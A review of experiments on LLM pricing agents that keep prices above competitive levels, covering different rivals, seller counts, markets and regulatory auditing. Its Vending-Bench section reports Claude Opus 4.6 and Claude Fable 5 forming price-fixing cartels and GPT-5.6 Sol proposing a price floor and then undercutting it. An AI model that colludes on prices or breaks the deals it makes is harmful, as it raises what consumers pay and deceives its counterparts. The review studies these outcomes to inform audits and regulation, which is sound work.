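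This second test matters because the researchers had picked their summary-based agents from a larger set, partly using measures that favour competitive outcomes. That makes these agents' competitive behaviour in the first market less surprising than it looks. The results for agents with full histories strengthen the original finding. Those agents kept prices high with a newer model from another company, and in a market where undercutting is far more profitable.

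Hiding rivals' prices does not reliably prevent high prices. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent with full histories with one that saw only summaries of its own results. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The lower of the two prices averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, about twice the top of the competitive range.

An auditor therefore needs to know more than the prompt to predict how an agent will price. A regulator might test a prompt with summarised data, find competitive prices and approve it, but a firm might then use the same prompt with full histories and end up near the monopoly price. The firm need not have an anticompetitive motive for choosing how to deploy the agent. Cost alone could favour summaries, since an agent that acts every 25 rounds needs 80 calls to the model over 2,000 rounds instead of 2,000.

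Bichler and colleagues recommend testing the whole pricing system in different markets and against different rivals, and keeping logs of the model's prompt, inputs and memory. Jain and Kiran's proposal would require firms to disclose their agents' prompts and whether the agents can access competitors' information. The evidence from Bichler and colleagues suggests that disclosing this access could be as useful to a regulator as disclosing the prompt.

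## Whether the result survives different rivals, more sellers and other markets

The market in the GPT-4 experiment had two sellers running the same model, constant demand, and a fixed length of 300 rounds. Fish and colleagues concede that "our economic environment is simple and does not capture many real-world complexities", and that they tested only one time horizon. They and other researchers have since relaxed most of these simplifications, with mixed results.

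### The authors' own checks

In theory, random demand can undermine tacit collusion because firms struggle to tell a rival's price cut from a drop in demand. Fish and colleagues therefore let the appeal of buying nothing vary slightly from round to round, and added a line to the prompt warning that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Over 21 runs with each prompt, prices and profits stayed above competitive levels.

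This was a mild test. According to the demand formula, the shocks change a firm's sales by about 5% when both firms charge the monopoly price, while a rival's price cut from 1.92 to 1.60 roughly halves the firm's sales. The agents could also see each other's prices, so they didn't need to infer a price cut from their own sales.

"Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" next raises the quality of one firm's product from 2 to 2.75. In 12 runs with each prompt, both firms still charged and earned more than they would have under competition.

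They also paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent. Both set supracompetitive prices, but the P2 agent charged less and earned more. The P1 agent charged less than P1 agents did against each other. A firm using P1 might be tempted to switch to P2, but the main experiment suggests that prices would stay supracompetitive even if both firms used P2.

In February 2026 the authors repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier by OpenAI. Over 21 runs the average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The average profit was 27.2, a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every round, each would have earned about 32.5, so prices in some runs were probably uneven or far too high.

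OpenAI has since released newer models, but the effect was not unique to GPT-4. Fish and colleagues report that their follow-up paper, *EconEvals* (2025), found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

All of the pricing checks kept to two sellers, and none paired models from different companies.

### Rivals with different goals, data or algorithms

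Keppo and colleagues argue that collusion between language models is fragile because real firms differ from one another. Their reasoning starts from a standard result about patience. Suppose two firms charge a high price, and each will return to the competitive price for good if the other cuts. A firm has no reason to cut if

$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}}{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{comp}}}$$

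where $\delta$ is the value it puts on next round's profit relative to this round's, and the three profits are what it earns in the round when it cuts, while both prices are high, and under competition.

For a price cut from 1.92 to 1.60 in Fish and colleagues' market, the right-hand side is (40.5 − 33.75) / (40.5 − 22.3), or about 0.37. The arrangement breaks down if either firm is less patient than this.

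Poor data has a similar effect. If the rival notices a cut only with probability $\rho$, punishment is less certain and the firm must be more patient:

$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}}}{\pi_{\text{cut}} - \pi_{\text{high}} + \rho\,(\pi_{\text{high}} - \pi_{\text{comp}})}$$

With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the threshold in the same example rises from 0.37 to about 0.86.

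To test these predictions, Keppo and colleagues ran pairs of agents in the same market, mainly using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. In the instructions, they set $\delta$ to 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. In the pairs with unequal data, only one agent could see its rival's past prices. They ran each pairing ten times with DeepSeek-R1 and five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices, with the difference from the competitive price in brackets.

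| Pair | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Both patient, unequal data | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |

With DeepSeek-R1, either difference removed more than half of the price rise. Theory predicts the direction of these effects but not their sizes. A seller that ignores the future should always undercut, which should bring prices all the way down to 1.47. Unequal data should have mattered less than it did, because a seller that can't see its rival's price can still see its own sales collapse, and for agents this patient, a 3% chance of detection would be enough to deter the cut to 1.60.

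In the run with unequal data described in the paper, the seller without price data settled at 1.60 and its rival at 1.55. The most profitable reply to 1.60 in a single round is about 1.53, so the better-informed seller was behaving almost like an ordinary competitor. Both still earned more than they would have at the competitive price. Prices can therefore stay somewhat high without a tacit understanding, because one seller doesn't change its price.

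The GPT-5-mini results are harder to reconcile with the view that the collusion is fragile. The mixed pairs charged less than the matched patient pair but still more than the monopoly price of 1.92, so the differences between agents brought prices closer to what a cartel would choose. Two firms that both charge 2.31 earn about 24 each, while two that both charge 2.00 earn about 33 each.

Keppo and colleagues also matched DeepSeek-R1 against Q-learning programs that had already trained against each other. Prices never settled within 1,000 rounds. The lower of the two final prices averaged 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning, and 8% when it continued to learn. Keppo and colleagues say this is because Q-learning programs cannot recognise a language model's attempts to cooperate.

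The simpler explanation may be that the partner was unfamiliar. Calvano's trained Q-learning programs also lost most of their coordination when paired with Q-learning programs they had not trained with. Bichler and colleagues found that language models earned high profits against standard learning algorithms and led sellers following simple undercutting rules to raise their prices. A rival with older software therefore can't be relied on to keep prices down.

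Prices also stayed high when the agents differed in size. When a 32-billion-parameter agent faced a 14-billion-parameter one, prices ended 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as for matched agents, but took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

### More than two sellers

Economists generally expect collusion to become harder as sellers are added. Keppo and colleagues tested this with up to five patient DeepSeek-R1 agents and reported price rises of 22% for two sellers, 36% for three, 11% for four and 3% for five. They measured every rise against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so these percentages understate the effect in markets with three or more sellers. The last three columns below follow from the demand formula.

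| Sellers | Price | Reported rise | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Measured against the right benchmark, four sellers did about as well as two. Three sellers priced at exactly the monopoly level of 2.00, although agents might also settle on a round number like that without calculating. The five-seller figure is the lowest of the five final prices, so the average was higher.

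The conventional view is better supported by how long prices took to settle. Prices counted as settled once all sellers had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. This took an average of 195 rounds with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four, while groups of five never settled within 1,000 rounds. However, the rule is harder for larger groups to meet, because a single stray price from any seller breaks it.

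The extra seller's behavior also matters. Garra's third seller priced randomly and lowered the others' prices, whereas the third seller here was another patient agent with a strong incentive to keep prices high.

### Four companies' models in one market

Competing firms may well buy pricing tools built on different companies' models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in a four-seller version of the same market. The agents ran on the cheapest models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. All the agents received the same shortened version of the P1 instructions, and they couldn't communicate. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

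The profit score in the table is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit score | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
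| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

GPT scored low because its prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because it competed.

The average score was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the matched ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly less profitable than the matched average, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level. After Lee corrects for testing seven mixed markets, that difference in profitability is borderline, significant in one test (p = 0.049) but not in another (p = 0.117).

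Lee's results seem to contradict those of Keppo and colleagues on two points. One is whether differences between sellers protect consumers, though the conflict here is smaller than it looks because the two experiments varied different things. Keppo's agents differed in their goals, data or type of algorithm, while Lee's differed only in the model, with the same goal and data. The closest comparison in Keppo's experiments is the large model against the small one, and prices stayed high there too.

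The conflict over the number of sellers is more genuine. Four Claude or four Gemini agents came close to the monopoly profit, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that four sellers make collusion fragile. The choice of model probably explains much of this, since Lee's four DeepSeek agents charged even less than Keppo's. But Lee also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, showed them 20 past rounds instead of 100, and gave no figure for how to value future profit. Lee's runs all continued to round 200, whereas Keppo's stopped once prices had settled. Comparing the two experiments cannot show how much each of these differences matters.

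Lee's data also suggest why prices stayed high. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 rounds and then mostly froze. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%.

That retaliation is weak, and undercutting would have been very profitable. If three sellers stay at the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from about 20 to 34 by charging 1.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit, and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. These agents look more inert than strategic, though consumers pay too much either way.

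Inertia may not last once firms compare results. In the markets that paired Gemini with DeepSeek, the DeepSeek agents charged about six cents less than the Gemini agents and earned more, so a firm whose agent keeps prices up for its rivals has a reason to replace it.

### Longer runs and stronger models

*Policing an Invisible Handshake*, by Bagaria, Wai and colleagues at the economic consultancy Keystone, repeated the original experiment with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. It used the P1 instructions and extended the runs from 300 rounds to 3,000. Across eight runs with each model, prices tended to fall to the competitive level. The reasoning model o3-mini reached that level within 500 to 700 rounds, while GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it by the end.

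The o3-mini result is a more serious challenge to the original study than the GPT-4o result, because o3-mini found the best price as a single seller in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only a third of its runs. The original study's runs may have ended before a similar decline could begin.

Bagaria and colleagues suggest that more capable models are less likely to keep prices high. The GPT-5.2 result counts against this, though those runs also stopped at 300 rounds. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) also provides evidence against it. In that experiment, language models chose a complete pricing rule in advance instead of a new price each round. Most picked a version of tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, with a high starting price. Reasoning models showed this pattern most strongly. Because tit-for-tat answers a price cut with a price cut, the retaliation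 is written into the rule and nobody has to infer it from price data.

Even if prices eventually fall, the delay could be costly for buyers. A firm that changes its prices once a day would need between 16 months and two years to complete 500 to 700 rounds. If it changed them every hour, it would need three to four weeks.

### Other markets without communication

The result also appears when firms choose quantities instead of prices. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied Cournot competition between two firms that could each make two products. In their main set-up, one firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm had the reverse costs. In a representative run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each firm took over the product it made more cheaply and left the other to its rival. Consumers' gains from trade fell to about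 73% of the competitive level.

Some specialisation is efficient when costs differ, so the loss to consumers is better evidence of collusion than the division itself. The agents also never re-entered a market they had left, although doing so would have raised their short-run profit. They divided the market even when their costs differed by only 1.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) later paired different companies' models in a similar market. Lee reports that these pairs colluded about as much as matched pairs. Lee also cites work by Agrawal and colleagues (2025) on collusion in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers post offers.

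*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) describes a different route to high prices, in which competing sellers share a language model. In the paper's mathematical model, the language model starts with some tendency to recommend a high price, and its developer periodically retrains it on the results of its recommendations. High prices become self-reinforcing if the recommendations follow that tendency reliably enough, but below a certain threshold only competitive pricing persists. Less frequent retraining makes the outcome more predictable because it averages out the chance variation that might have restored competition.

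This mechanism can't explain the GPT-4 result, because OpenAI did not train on those agents' queries. The mechanism also depends on developers retraining their models on sellers' pricing results.

### When agents can send messages

In all the experiments just described, agents could influence each other only through the market. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, removed that restriction in Vending-Bench, a test in which models run simulated vending-machine businesses. In its Arena version, several agents compete at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there.

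Later models have varied in their willingness to collude. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, which it called "risky and probably against the rules" in reasoning the company quotes in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. In a more recent test, described in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), agents could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

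Fish and colleagues cite the Opus 4.6 result as a sign that real markets could turn out worse than their simulation. That is plausible, but price-fixing by email is a different problem from the one they studied because it leaves a written record of an agreement. Investigators have no such record when agents respond only to prices.

### Evidence from real markets

There is still no good field evidence on whether language models raise prices. Keppo and colleagues say that firms adopted these tools too recently for enough public data to exist. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* reports that the commercial services Seller Snap, Feedvisor and Aura offer fully autonomous AI repricing, but this shows only that firms can buy such tools.

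Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a small trial in which language-model agents chose the stock and prices for seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. One agent or team ran the machines at each site, so the trial did not test competition between agents.

The closest evidence is about pricing software in general. Fish and colleagues cite research by Adams and colleagues (2026) showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But these firms may differ from others in many ways, and markups can grow faster without collusion.

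A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024) is more relevant. As Lee summarises it, margins rose in local two-station markets after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues suggest from this that collusion may require similar algorithms. But two stations can automate their pricing with different products, so the study is better evidence that both rivals need pricing software than that they need similar software.
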